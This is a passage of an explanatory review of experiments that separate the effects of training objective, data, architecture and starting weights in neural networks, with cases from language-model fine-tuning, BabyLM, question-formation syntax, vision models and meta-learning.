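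A language model's training text includes reports by people who took out the bulb, and the model can learn the result from them, so its data is not passive in the strictest sense. But during pretraining it can't test an idea that nobody wrote about, or check a report that it has misunderstood. Models with tools can do both, for example by running a program to see whether a suspected line causes the fault.

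An acting learner shapes its own data, so its objective and its data are hard to treat as separate explanations. In thogiti's notation, the learner chooses an action *aₜ* based on its history *hₜ*, and its next observation comes from *P*(*x* | *aₜ*, *hₜ*, world), so changing the reward also changes the data. If a curious robot learns faster than an incurious one, the cause could be its objective or the more interesting things it has seen. thogiti concludes that we should explain the whole loop of body, world, memory and culture.

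Researchers can record one learner's experience and train another on it, as Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney did in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). One network played Atari games, while a second network with the same architecture, objective and learning rule trained on exactly the same examples without choosing any of the moves. The passive network usually played far worse. It sometimes overestimated the value of a move that the active network seldom made, and its data then contained too few examples of that move to correct the error. The active network would have corrected the same error by trying the move and getting less reward than it predicted.

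The same data can be more useful to the learner that produced them than to another learner, because they test the first learner's own mistakes. An experiment that gives both learners the same data keeps the objective and the data separate, but a study that lets an acting learner gather its own data measures their joint effect.

### Supervised and reward-based training compared

The same difficulty affects the most direct comparisons of the two kinds of training in language models. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then tested it under changed rules. After a first round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they continued training with either more example answers or rewards. One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during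 training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other, a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". The table gives the percentage correct under the new rules in the text-only versions of the tasks.

| Task | Before further training | After more examples | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation, per step | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |

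Further supervised training nearly destroyed the model's ability to navigate under the new rules, while rewards improved it. The gain from rewards in the card game was small, and 15% is still a poor score. Without some earlier supervised training, the model didn't follow instructions well enough to learn from rewards.

The experiment does not support a claim as broad as the title. The supervised training examples all had the same instructions, so a model could do well without reading the rule about face cards. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Lin, Sang and colleagues varied the instructions during training, and supervised models then performed well under new rules. When the examples also included worked reasoning, these models did better on harder problems too, and matched or beat models trained with rewards. Much of the original failure seems to have come from the training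 data.

Researchers also disagree about what rewards add. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found that models trained with rewards solved more problems at the first attempt, but the original models solved more when each model had up to hundreds of attempts. In these experiments, rewards mostly made the model produce more often what it could already produce occasionally. AlphaProof's new proofs suggest that longer training with a reliable checker can take a model beyond what it could already produce.

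*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) comes closest to separating the effect of the reward from that of the data. It finds that when models learn a new task equally well, those trained with rewards lose fewer of their old abilities than those trained on examples. The paper suggests this is because a model learning from its own attempts starts with answers it was already likely to give, so it can improve without changing much. An expert's answers may be equally correct but much further from anything the model would write. In a small test with handwritten digits, the researchers worked out which correct answers required the least change and used them for supervised training. That model forgot even less than the one trained with rewards.

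## Experiments that change the objective and keep the architecture

Researchers can measure the effect of an objective by training several copies of one network on the same data, each with a different loss. Changing only the objective is difficult, because a model that classifies sentences as good or bad needs a different output layer from one that predicts words, and its training data must include bad sentences. Most experiments therefore change something besides the objective, and the more they change, the weaker they are as evidence.

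### Moving the right verb

To turn "The cook can call the guests who will pay" into a question, English speakers move "can" to the front and say "Can the cook call the guests who will pay?" Two rules would produce this question. One moves the first auxiliary in the sentence (a helping verb such as "can", "will" or "does"), and the other moves the main verb's auxiliary. The rules give different results for "The cook who can bake will pay." Moving the main verb's auxiliary gives "Will the cook who can bake pay?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the cook who bake will pay?", which no English speaker would say.

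Linguists call the earliest-auxiliary rule linear because it depends only on word order. The main-verb rule is hierarchical because a speaker has to know that "who can bake" is a phrase inside the subject. Noam Chomsky used questions like these to argue that children must be born with some grammar, since few of the sentences they hear would rule out the linear rule.

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained small transformers from scratch on 100,000 examples to see which rule they would adopt. Half of the examples paired a statement with its question, and every pair fitted both rules. In the other half, the models only had to copy a statement. Some of these statements were like the one about the cook who can bake, but their question forms never appeared in training. The researchers then tested the models on those questions and checked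 which auxiliary they put first. A model would score 0% if it followed the linear rule and 100% if it followed the hierarchical rule.

The objectives differed mainly in how much of each example counted towards the loss. One of the paper's examples consists of a statement, a marker indicating that a question should follow, and the question, for a total of 21 tokens. Language modelling, the ordinary next-token objective, computes the loss over all 21 tokens. Prefix language modelling computes it over only the ten tokens of the question. Classification computes it on a single prediction, which auxiliary should come first. The researchers also tried cloze completion, in which the model fills in missing auxiliaries, and sequence-to-sequence training, in which one half of a network reads the statement and the other half writes the question.

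With every objective, the models did almost perfectly on new sentences of the kinds they had practised. On the sentences that separate the two rules, language modelling averaged about 75% over five runs, and some runs reached 100%. No other objective matched this, even when the researchers varied the network's depth, width and number of attention heads (the components that carry information between words). The next best result was 60%, from prefix language modelling in a 12-layer network. A recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time, also learned the hierarchical rule from language modelling but not from sequence-to-sequence training.

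Prefix language modelling provides the cleanest comparison. Its better version used the same network, examples and order of prediction as language modelling, and left out only the loss on the statement. Training to predict statements evidently made the models more likely to form questions correctly, but the size of the effect varies with the task. Language modelling was the only objective that did well on all five tasks in the paper, but with some settings the prefix version equalled it on German questions and on turning active sentences into passive ones.

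Ahuja and colleagues explain the result by simplicity. They treat each rule as part of a grammar *G* that could have generated the training sentences *D*, and compare grammars by

log *P*(*G* | *D*) = log *P*(*D* | *G*) + log *P*(*G*) + constant.

The term *P*(*D* | *G*) is higher for a grammar that fits the sentences closely, and *P*(*G*) is higher for a short grammar. A linear grammar has to describe a phrase such as "the cook who can bake" again for every place where it can occur, while a hierarchical grammar describes it once and reuses it. The linear rule is simpler if a model only has to pick an auxiliary, but the hierarchical grammar may be simpler overall if the model has to account for every word. The researchers also found a dataset for which the linear grammar had the higher probability, and the transformers trained on it failed to learn the hierarchical rule. This is a correlation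 over a few artificial datasets, but the theory could easily have failed the test.

Both rules seem to exist inside the network for most of training. Early on, when one model was scoring 30%, the researchers switched off different sets of its attention heads. Switching off one set left a network that scored 100%, while switching off another left one that scored 0% but still handled familiar sentences perfectly. They also trained a model with 10,000 additional examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule. It generalised perfectly after a few thousand steps, and they could no longer find a subnetwork that followed the linear rule. A modest change in the data therefore determined which rule the model learned, which the objective had left partly to chance.

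These experiments are evidence against the simplest complaint about next-token prediction, because models trained on it generalised more like humans than models trained on the other objectives. However, the other objectives were narrower versions of next-token prediction, so none of them added a training signal that language modelling lacks, as innate signals might do for a child. The models also saw 2.4 million examples, counting repeats, to reach an average of 75%.

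### People and models learning the same language

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, made a similar comparison between predicting sentences and judging them, and tested the models against people's brain activity. They taught Brocanto2, an artificial language with 13 words for describing moves in a board game, to 102 adult native speakers of Mandarin. The participants practised on seven consecutive days. Each time, they heard a phrase or sentence while watching the piece or move it described, judged whether it was correctly formed, and then saw a tick or a cross. Nobody told them the rules. A scanner recorded their brain activity on day 1, and on day 7 they judged 144 new items without feedback.

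The researchers trained transformers of one design, with two layers and about 15 million parameters, on text in the same language. One model learned to predict the next token. Another learned from corrective feedback: it classified each sentence as grammatical or ungrammatical, then received the right label. A control model made the same judgements but learned by reinforcement, receiving a reward for each correct one. A fourth model combined prediction and corrective feedback.

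Yang and colleagues compared models with brains using representational similarity analysis. For each of the 41,328 pairs of the 288 training items, they measured how much the two patterns of activity in a small brain region differed, and how much the model's internal states differed. A model is aligned with a region if the pairs that differ most in the model also tend to differ most in the region. The researchers put several models into one regression, together with an untrained network, sentence length and the block of the experiment, to measure what each model explained that the other predictors couldn't.

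The prediction model explained the largest share of unique variance in brain activity, even though the people in the scanner were judging sentences. It also aligned better than the other models in 8 of 12 brain networks. The table shows the results of training each main type of model ten times from different random starting weights.

| Training | Performance on its own task | Runs with significant brain alignment | Average correlation between the brain maps of two runs |
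|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 91% of generated sentences new and grammatical (main run) | 10 of 10 | 0.86–0.87 |
| Feedback | 100% of judgements correct (main run) | 4 of 10 | 0.11–0.13 |
| Reward | 96% of judgements correct (average of ten runs) | 0 of 10 | not given |

The feedback model's internal states were about as consistent between runs as the prediction model's, but the brain regions that matched them changed from one run to the next. Its brain maps are therefore poor evidence about where the brain processes feedback. The reward model's failure to align with the brain is more consistent, and it shows that a model can learn the task very well without resembling the brain.

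Yang and colleagues don't conclude that people learn language by predicting it, and write that their results don't establish prediction as either necessary or sufficient. Another explanation for the prediction model's better fit to the brain is that it keeps more information. To predict the next word, it has to keep track of the words so far and how they combine, while a model that judges sentences can discard everything except a yes or a no. A person who hears a sentence and watches the matching move will represent its words and meaning regardless of how she learned them, so a model that keeps this information should fit her brain better.

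The difference between feedback and reward is harder to interpret. With only two possible answers, learning that an answer was wrong also reveals the right one. As with imitation and reward in next-token prediction, the average correction from reward equals the correction from feedback multiplied by the probability that the model already assigned to the right answer. The two methods therefore push a network in the same direction on a given sentence, but they weight sentences differently. The difference between four aligned runs and none could also be due to chance. If both methods were equally likely to produce alignment, four successes in twenty runs would all come from the same method about 9% of the time. Yang and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out a role for reinforcement learning in people.

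The inputs also changed with the objectives. The researchers trained the prediction model on only the 144 grammatical sentences, but they trained the feedback model on ungrammatical sentences too and gave it labels. They say their comparisons don't separate the objective from the rest of a model's training. When they trained another prediction model on 288 grammatical sentences, including corrected versions of the ungrammatical ones, it showed the same alignment with the brain as the first. So the amount of text doesn't explain the difference, but the errors and labels still could.

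The pattern was reversed for differences between people. Yang and colleagues built a separate model of each learner from their judgements on the first two days and used it to forecast their score on day 7. The correlation between forecast and score was 0.27. It rose to 0.43 when the models were also trained to match day-1 brain activity in regions aligned with the feedback model, increasing the share of variation between people that the forecasts explained from 7% to about 18%. Training the models to match brain activity related to the prediction model gave no significant improvement.

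This part of the study is only suggestive. The advantage of feedback-related over prediction-related activity barely reached significance (*p* = 0.047), and the regions came from a model whose brain maps were hard to reproduce. The researchers partly addressed the second problem by taking both kinds of signal from the same language regions, where the feedback-related forecast still worked. However, a simpler statistical method did about equally well with either kind of signal, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.26. These correlations aren't directly comparable with 0.43 because the simpler method forecast the scores of people it had not been fitted to, but one would still expect it to show some difference between the two kinds of signal.

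Combining objectives had mixed effects on the models' own performance. Adding feedback to prediction raised the share of new, grammatical sentences from 91% to 96%, while adding reward lowered it to 79%. The study can't show which objective reduces the amount of experience a learner needs. Over the week, people made about 2,000 judgements and reached 79% accuracy, whereas the feedback model had up to 46,000 presentations and reached 100%. The people also already spoke Mandarin and had studied English, while the models began with random weights.

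### Mixing next-token and masked prediction

The BabyLM Challenge compares objectives on real language. Its most successful text model so far is GPT-BERT, which won both text tracks in 2024 by mixing next-token and masked prediction. In ordinary masked prediction, the network predicts a hidden word at the word's own position. GPT-BERT predicts it one position earlier, as a next-token model would. This lets one network learn both tasks without separate outputs, and its designers only have to choose how often to train it on each.

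*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-BERT averaged 75.7 in the 100-million-word track, against 64.8 for the best baseline, and 70.4 in the 10-million-word track, against 61.6. The gaps are large, but the objective was not the only difference. The team also modified the architecture and chose its own training text, and LTG-BERT, the best baseline in the larger track, had trained unstably. Another team's AntLM is better evidence that mixing the objectives itself helps. It switched objectives between passes over the text, and its best schedule for LTG-BERT was 6 passes of next-token prediction, 60 of masked prediction, then 6 of next-token prediction. AntLM also beat the baselines, though it scored lower than GPT-BERT.

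Hu and colleagues tried to separate the contributions by regressing the entries' scores on the methods each team reported using. A new objective was associated with a gain of 4.5 points, a new dataset with 4.8 and a change of architecture with 3.5. These estimates don't isolate the effects of the changes, because teams chose their own methods and the regression didn't account for the amount of computation or for interactions between methods. Entries with more computation tended to score higher, so the 4.5 points for a new objective may include gains from longer training.

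In 2025, the BabyLM organisers limited training to ten passes through the text and used GPT-BERT as a baseline, which made the comparison much cleaner. They trained three versions with the same architecture, text and training settings but different ratios of next-token to masked prediction (15 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 15). The table gives scores for the 100-million-word track from Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. The language score covers grammar and understanding, while the human-likeness score includes how well a model's predictions match people's reading times and the way they inflect invented words.

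| Model | Language score | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, mostly next-token prediction | 62.0 | 22.5 |
| GPT-BERT, equal mixture | 62.7 | 24.2 |
| GPT-BERT, mostly masked prediction | 63.0 | 18.5 |
| Simple-Diffusion | 58.4 | 12.6 |
| GPT-2, next-token prediction only | 55.4 | 17.1 |

Changing the ratio this much moved the language score by only one point. Even that ranking depends on how the models are tested, because the GPT-BERT scores in the table come from using the models in the masked style. When the organisers used the same models as ordinary next-token predictors, the version with mostly masked training fell to 57.8 and the other two scored about 60. GPT-2 scored about seven points below GPT-BERT, but it has a different architecture and the organisers trained it with different settings. Every GPT-BERT version trained on both objectives, so a small amount of each may be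 enough. If it isn't, most of GPT-BERT's advantage comes from its architecture and settings.

The table also shows that the 2025 winners were not the best models. Simple-Diffusion scored 4.6 points below the best baseline in its track but won the language prize because baselines were not eligible. Charpentier and colleagues write in their published abstract that entries in this track beat earlier methods, but the scores don't support this. The winner of the 10-million-word track used adaptive masking, which hides the words the model currently predicts worst. It scored 58.3 on language, against 57.3 for the best baseline, but only 8.4 on human-likeness. A closely related model scored 58.0 on language and 26.7 on human-likeness, so the two scores can vary quite independently.

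The results available from 2026 make it look less likely that one objective is best for every purpose. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports on a separate competition with a limit of 102 million Chinese words. The overall winner combined masked prediction with an additional objective, predicting the pronunciation of characters in pinyin, the standard romanisation of Chinese. It scored 91.56 on knowledge of characters, while the organisers' small baselines scored around 52. However, its training text also contained 6.76 million words of facts about characters. The runner-up added such facts without the extra objective and still scored 81.46, so the data probably account for much of the gain.

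The winning team also tried adding next-token prediction in the manner of GPT-BERT, and performance fell. The team attributed the drop to the tests, which all let a model use the text on both sides of a word, so practice at predicting from the left alone takes up training without improving the score. Song and colleagues conclude that the value of such a change depends on the evaluation. Among the small models that the organisers trained themselves, BERT with masked prediction scored 57.7 on understanding, while two next-token models with different architectures scored 56.9 and 55.9. The two next-token models thus differ from each other by about as much as the better of them differs from BERT.

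The findings of the fourth English challenge, which BabyLM is holding at the EMNLP 2026 conference, don't seem to be out yet.

### Why diffusion models gain more from rereading

Simple-Diffusion belongs to a family of models that may suit scarce data better than its BabyLM score suggests. In training, a masked diffusion model picks a share *t* between 0 and 1 at random, hides about that share of the tokens in a passage, and predicts the hidden ones. The loss for one such trial is

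(1/*t*) Σ −log *Q*(*xᵢ* | visible tokens),

where the sum runs over the hidden tokens *xᵢ*. This is essentially the random-share masking that removed the reversal curse in the experiments of Kitouni and colleagues. To write a text, the model starts with every position hidden and fills them in over several steps.

This objective helps when the model trains on the same passage repeatedly. A ten-token passage gives a next-token model the same ten problems each time, each with a fixed context. A diffusion model may have to predict any of the ten tokens from any selection of the other nine, which makes 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 problems. It therefore still gets new problems long after the next-token model has begun to memorise its answers. But many of these problems are very hard because little of the passage is visible, so the diffusion model learns more slowly at first.

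In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues trained next-token and diffusion models on fixed amounts of text, with increasing numbers of passes. The next-token models were better early on, but then got worse on new text as they memorised the training text. The diffusion models kept improving and eventually overtook them. For the diffusion models, repeated text stayed nearly as useful as fresh text for about 100 passes, compared with about four for the next-token models.

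*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same crossover, which came earlier for larger models and later with more text. A diffusion model with a billion parameters, trained only on repeated passes over a billion tokens, scored above 56% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for everyday descriptions, and above 33% on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Guessing would give 25% on either test. A billion tokens is around ten times as much language as a twelve-year-old has heard, but a tiny fraction of what current models are trained on.

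These gains require a lot of computation, which may be why Simple-Diffusion did not do better. BabyLM limits training to ten passes over the data, and a diffusion model could easily need more than that to overtake other models.

Both groups describe part of the gain as data augmentation, which means making extra training examples by altering existing ones. Hiding a different set of words on each pass produces a new version of the text. If that is the whole explanation, the direction of prediction doesn't matter much, and a next-token model should benefit from similar treatment. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) supports this view. In its ablations, most of the benefit came from randomly masking the input. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and a stronger penalty on large weights produced similar gains. Ni and colleagues disagree that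 augmentation explains so much of the gain. In their experiments, adding noise to the inputs or parameters of next-token models helped but didn't close the gap.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a fair baseline. Developers chose the usual settings for next-token training when text was plentiful and models saw it about once, so those settings do little to prevent memorisation. A comparison that uses them for 100 passes through the same text will exaggerate the benefit of changing the objective. It seems fairly well established that random masking helps a model learn more from repeated text. It is still unclear whether masking helps more than the best available precautions against memorisation.

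If the augmentation account is right, it may also apply to people. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* compares masked prediction to working out a word you missed while listening to someone. A child in a noisy kitchen may hear "time for your bath" many times, missing a different part each time, and would get varied practice from one phrase. Nobody has measured how much this contributes to learning a language, and the variation would come from the child's experience as much as from the brain's objective.

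### Objective, data and architecture in vision

Researchers in computer vision have compared more combinations of objective, data and architecture, mainly because they can download hundreds of trained models. In *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2023), Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues compared models with three sets of human similarity judgements. In one task, people saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. For each model, the researchers paired the two pictures that produced the most similar internal states and counted the third as the model's answer. The objective and the training data affected agreement with people much more than architecture and size, which had almost no effect.

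Comparing finished models makes it hard to isolate the effect of the objective, because their developers have often changed several things at once. For example, models that learn to match pictures with captions usually train on far more varied pictures than models that learn to assign labels. Conwell, Prince and colleagues addressed this problem in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation in brains and machines* (2024), which compared 224 models with brain activity, using sets of models that differed in only one respect. Neither the architecture nor the objective made much difference to how well the models matched brain activity. The training pictures had the largest and most consistent effect.

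The two studies agree about architecture but disagree about the objective, perhaps because they used different measures. Conwell and colleagues found that models with clearly different internal states predicted brain activity equally well, and suspected that the usual methods for fitting models to brains are too flexible to distinguish them. A failure to find an effect of the objective on brain fit is therefore weak evidence that the objective doesn't matter. Odd-one-out judgements may be more sensitive to the objective.

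Researchers have also studied whether models recognise things by shape or by texture. If a picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, people nearly always say "cat", while standard image classifiers tend to say "elephant". Hermann, Chen and Kornblith studied the causes in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). Changing the objective or the architecture had small effects, and every combination still favoured texture. Blurring the training pictures, adding noise, changing their colours and cropping them less severely had a much larger effect and produced models that mostly chose shape.

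Jaini, Clark and Geirhos seemed to find a much stronger effect of the objective in *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023). An ordinary classifier learns *P*(label | picture). A generative classifier uses a model of *P*(picture | label) and chooses the label under which the picture is most probable. They used image generators such as Google's Imagen, which learn to remove noise from pictures with the help of a caption. They added noise to a test picture and had the generator remove it, once with the caption for "cat" and once with the caption for "elephant", and repeated this with different noise. They took the caption that gave the smaller error as the answer. Imagen classified by shape 99% of the time, and its mistakes resembled people's more closely than any earlier model's had.

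However, Imagen also differs from an ordinary classifier in its architecture and its training data, an enormous collection of captioned pictures. As a control in the same paper, the researchers trained a standard classifier, ResNet-50, on pictures with the kind of noise that diffusion models learn to remove, and its preference for shape rose from 21% to 78%. Altering the pictures thus produced most of the change, while the objective and architecture stayed the same. As with diffusion models of text, much of the apparent effect of the objective could come from the varied inputs it requires.

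A later study provides better evidence that the objective has an effect of its own. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), Li, Kumar and Pathak trained generative classifiers on the same labelled data as ordinary ones, without pretraining on captioned pictures. They tested them on data where a cue that had predicted the label in training no longer did. If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, an ordinary classifier can reduce most of its loss by recognising grass, and training then does little to make it learn about cows. A generative classifier has to model the whole picture, including the cow, because every part of it counts towards the loss. The generative classifiers did best on five standard tests of this kind, which included both pictures and text.

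The explanation resembles the one for question formation, where models more often learned the human rule if they also had to predict the statement. But it has limits. In a simple mathematical model by Li and colleagues, which kind of classifier does better depends on the data. Accounting for everything can waste effort on details that don't matter, and an ordinary classifier may well do better if its training pictures already show cows on beaches and in barns.

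## Experiments that change the architecture or the starting weights

Most of the networks described so far began with random weights, which developers use because they have no better guess. A newborn's brain probably starts with something better. If so, researchers who compare only architectures with random starting weights could credit one architecture with an advantage that better starting weights would also provide. They can test this possibility by using meta-learning to find starting weights that suit a family of tasks.

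### How meta-learning finds starting weights

Each round of meta-learning uses a new task, with some examples for training and others for testing. The network begins with the weights *w*₀ and takes one learning step on the training examples:

*w*′ = *w*₀ − α ⊙ ∂*L*_train/∂*w*₀.

This is the usual learning rule, except that α contains a separate step size for every connection (⊙ means multiplying item by item). A program then measures the loss on the test examples, *L*_test(*w*′), and adjusts *w*₀ and α to reduce the average test loss over many tasks. The inner objective, *L*_train, rewards doing well on one task, while the outer objective rewards doing well after a little learning.

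Suppose a network has a single weight, which is its estimate of how many grams of salt a kitchen puts in a litre of soup. The loss is the squared error, and a training step with a step size of 0.25 moves the estimate halfway to the correct amount. Three kitchens use 8, 10 and 12 grams. If the network starts at zero, one step in each kitchen takes its estimate to 4, 5 and 6, with an average squared error of 25.7. If it starts at 10, its estimates are 9, 10 and 11, with an average squared error of 0.7, so meta-learning on these kitchens would set the starting weight to 10. But starting at 10 is worse than starting at zero for a hospital kitchen that uses 2 grams, because one step takes the estimate to 6 instead of 1.

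A learner with good starting weights therefore appears to learn fast if we see only the last stage of its training. Starting weights are a third possible explanation for the human advantage, beside the objective and the architecture, but an incomplete one, because something had to produce them. In meta-learning, they come from training on an outer objective over a great deal of earlier experience.

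### The same tasks in four architectures

Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* whether good starting weights could make up for an unsuitable architecture. They meta-trained 430 networks of four kinds: multilayer perceptrons, which connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next; convolutional networks, which pass small filters over a picture and so can detect the same pattern anywhere in it; LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read their input piece by piece and keep a running memory; and transformers.

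In one task, the networks learned concepts such as "red and striped" from labelled examples. There were 16 possible objects, shown either as pictures or as strings of four binary digits. With five examples and random starting weights, accuracy after 200 training steps ranged from 64% to 73%, depending on the architecture and the input format. With meta-learned starting weights, every network reached between 82% and 86% after a single step. The gap between the best and worst combinations of architecture and format fell from ten percentage points to less than four.

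A harder task was to sort handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets into 20 classes after seeing five examples of each. Random guessing would get 5% right. The table shows the percentage correct with random starting weights, with weights meta-learned from 30 other alphabets, and with weights meta-learned from only the ancient alphabets among those 30.

| Architecture | Random start | 30 alphabets | Ancient alphabets only |
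|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 73.6 | 94.9 | 89.8 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 28.5 | 75.3 | 60.1 |
| Transformer | 11.9 | 89.6 | 55.4 |
| LSTM | 8.3 | 26.0 | 10.7 |

The transformer scored barely above chance without good starting weights but came close to the convolutional network with them. The LSTM stayed far behind even with good starting weights, and the transformer lost much of its gain when the earlier alphabets were less varied. The convolutional network hardly needed the variety, because its filters already treat a stroke the same way wherever it appears. Architecture mattered most when the earlier training lacked variety.

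Every architecture failed when the new tasks were too different from the old ones. Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained networks to infer remainders, such as the remainder when a number is divided by 7, for divisors from 1 to 20. They then tested divisors from 21 to 40. The average squared error was below 0.3 on the familiar divisors but above 50 for every network on the new ones, even with 100 examples covering the full range of numbers. Networks that started from random weights and took ten ordinary training steps on the same 100 examples had errors between 22 and 49, so the meta-learned weights were a worse starting point than random ones. One LSTM kept producing curves that resembled those for the small divisors, even though the examples clearly didn't fit them.

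The study doesn't completely isolate starting weights, because the method also learns α, which is part of the learning rule. The five examples were also a small part of what the networks had learned from, since meta-training had already included at least 40,000 tasks. Still, the results show why it is risky to infer an architecture from behaviour. Two learners that pick up a concept equally fast may have very different architectures, and a difference in speed may have nothing to do with architecture.

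### Giving a network a preference for simple languages

*Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) applies meta-learning to language. A Bayesian learner gives each possible grammar a probability before it sees any data, and uses this prior to choose between grammars that fit the data. Such learners need few examples but are too slow to use on ordinary English. McCoy and Griffiths wanted a neural network with the same preferences.

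The experiment began with a program that generates artificial languages by combining a few basic operations. One operation repeats a pattern, which gives the language AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. English has a similar pattern in "under the vase on the table in the library", where prepositions and noun phrases alternate. The program produces languages with short definitions more often than those with long ones. In each round of meta-learning, a copy of an LSTM learned to predict the next symbol in one of these languages. The meta-learning procedure then used the copy's errors on new strings to adjust the original network's starting weights.

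McCoy and Griffiths then tested the network on 56 languages that were not in its meta-training. It needed about as few examples as a Bayesian learner built by Yang and Piantadosi, while a network with the same architecture and learning procedure but random starting weights needed around ten times as many. The meta-trained network also learned each language in at most two and a half minutes, while the Bayesian learner took between a minute and a week. When both kinds of network were then trained on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to children, the meta-trained one did better on recursion and on priming (the tendency to reuse a sentence structure just heard), even though none of its meta-training had been in English. The method worked less well for transformers, so here the architecture limited how much the starting weights could help.

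*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the network has acquired a prior at all. A Bayesian learner judges a grammar by its fit to the data and its simplicity, as in Ahuja and colleagues' comparison of grammars, and it penalizes complexity throughout learning. The meta-trained network's objective rewards only fit. The network's preference for simple languages is in its starting weights, and each training step can erase some of that preference.

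McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the networks fitted their training strings more closely and got worse on new ones. The decline was clearest in languages with a large variety of strings. In some other languages, nearly every test string had appeared in training, which hid the decline.

The comment also objects to the scoring, which considered only the 25 most frequent strings in each language. Each string in one language is some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. After training on 1,000 examples with at most 16 *a*'s each, the network had a perfect score. But it could end strings correctly only up to 38 *a*'s, and only up to 45 after 100,000 examples. The Bayesian learner had found the actual rule, which works for any length. An LSTM can represent that rule too, so the architecture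 didn't prevent the network from learning it.

These are good reasons to doubt that the network reasons like a Bayesian learner. They weaken the claim about sample efficiency less, since Well and colleagues accept that meta-learning may be a good way to choose starting weights. It is also unclear whether people would pass the stricter test. Few can follow a sentence with even three clauses nested inside one another, so failing at a depth of 39 might not make a network less humanlike. The dispute does show that the distinction between starting weights and objectives is not always sharp. A preference in the starting weights lasts only while training is short, whereas the same preference in the objective is permanent.

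### Whether evolution resembles pretraining

People sometimes compare evolution with pretraining, since both happen before the learning under study and give the learner a starting point that isn't random. If the comparison held, a five-year-old would have learned to talk from 60 million words plus the experience of all her ancestors, and much of the gap in data between humans and machines would come from not counting that experience.

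The comparison between pretraining and evolution fails because the two pass on different things. A pretrained model keeps every connection strength, including those that store facts such as Elvis's birthplace. The genome is too small to record the strength of every connection in a brain, and no child is born knowing a word of English. A baby adopted from Korea by a French family will grow up speaking French, so whatever evolution provides for language has to suit all human languages. A preference for some kinds of grammar over others, like the one McCoy and Griffiths tried to create, fits that requirement much better than a network pretrained on English does.

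Evolution is also closer to meta-learning than to pretraining in what it rewards. Pretraining scores a network's current predictions, regardless of what it might learn later. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, which depends partly on what they have learned by adulthood, just as the outer objective depends on performance after a learning step. But a meta-learning program can calculate how to change every starting weight, while selection is guided by little more than the number of offspring from a whole life. Besides starting weights, mutations can alter the architecture, the learning rule and the built-in objectives, most of which the experiments above held fixed.

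If evolution had mainly given people weights fitted to their ancestors' tasks, one might expect them to fail at unfamiliar tasks as badly as the networks that knew only small divisors. People's success at mathematics, which Sutskever pointed to, may mean that evolution passed on something more general. Evolution can also pass on nearly finished skills. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that some prey animals walk within hours of birth, helped by practice in the womb, whereas a human baby takes more than 5,000 hours to start crawling. People seem to inherit fewer such skills than many animals that learn less. McCoy and Griffiths make no claim about what evolution passed on. They use meta-learning to build a network with known preferences, and say that human preferences may have a different origin and may not be in the starting weights.

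### Architecture and the rules of grammar

Some of the best evidence for architecture comes from the question-formation test, in which a network turns a statement into a question by moving either the first auxiliary (a linear rule) or the main verb's auxiliary (a hierarchical rule). In *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?* (2020), McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained several network designs on this task and a similar one about verb tense. Every design feature they varied affected which rule the networks adopted, including features with no obvious link to grammar. But only networks whose connections followed the sentence's phrase structure favoured the hierarchical rule on both tasks. The researchers had to supply these networks with the phrase structure, which is a large part of what a child has to discover.

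McCoy, Frank and Linzen concluded that human-like generalisation requires syntactic structure in the architecture. Later experiments by Ahuja and colleagues weaken this conclusion. Their transformers had no built-in phrase structure but still adopted the hierarchical rule most of the time when they were trained to predict every word. McCoy, Frank and Linzen had trained their networks only to turn one sentence into another, an objective that also failed to produce the hierarchical rule in Ahuja's experiments. A tree-shaped architecture therefore seems to have made up for an objective that did little to encourage the rule. This is a real example of the overlap shown in the invented table of error rates.

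In *How Poor Is the Stimulus?*, Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained an LSTM and a transformer to predict the next word in speech that children hear, using 9.6 million words from CHILDES, a collection of conversations with children. The transformer favoured the hierarchical rule in 26% of cases and the LSTM in 15%, according to a review by Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. So the objective that had worked for Ahuja and colleagues did not work with these data, and changing the architecture made only a modest difference.

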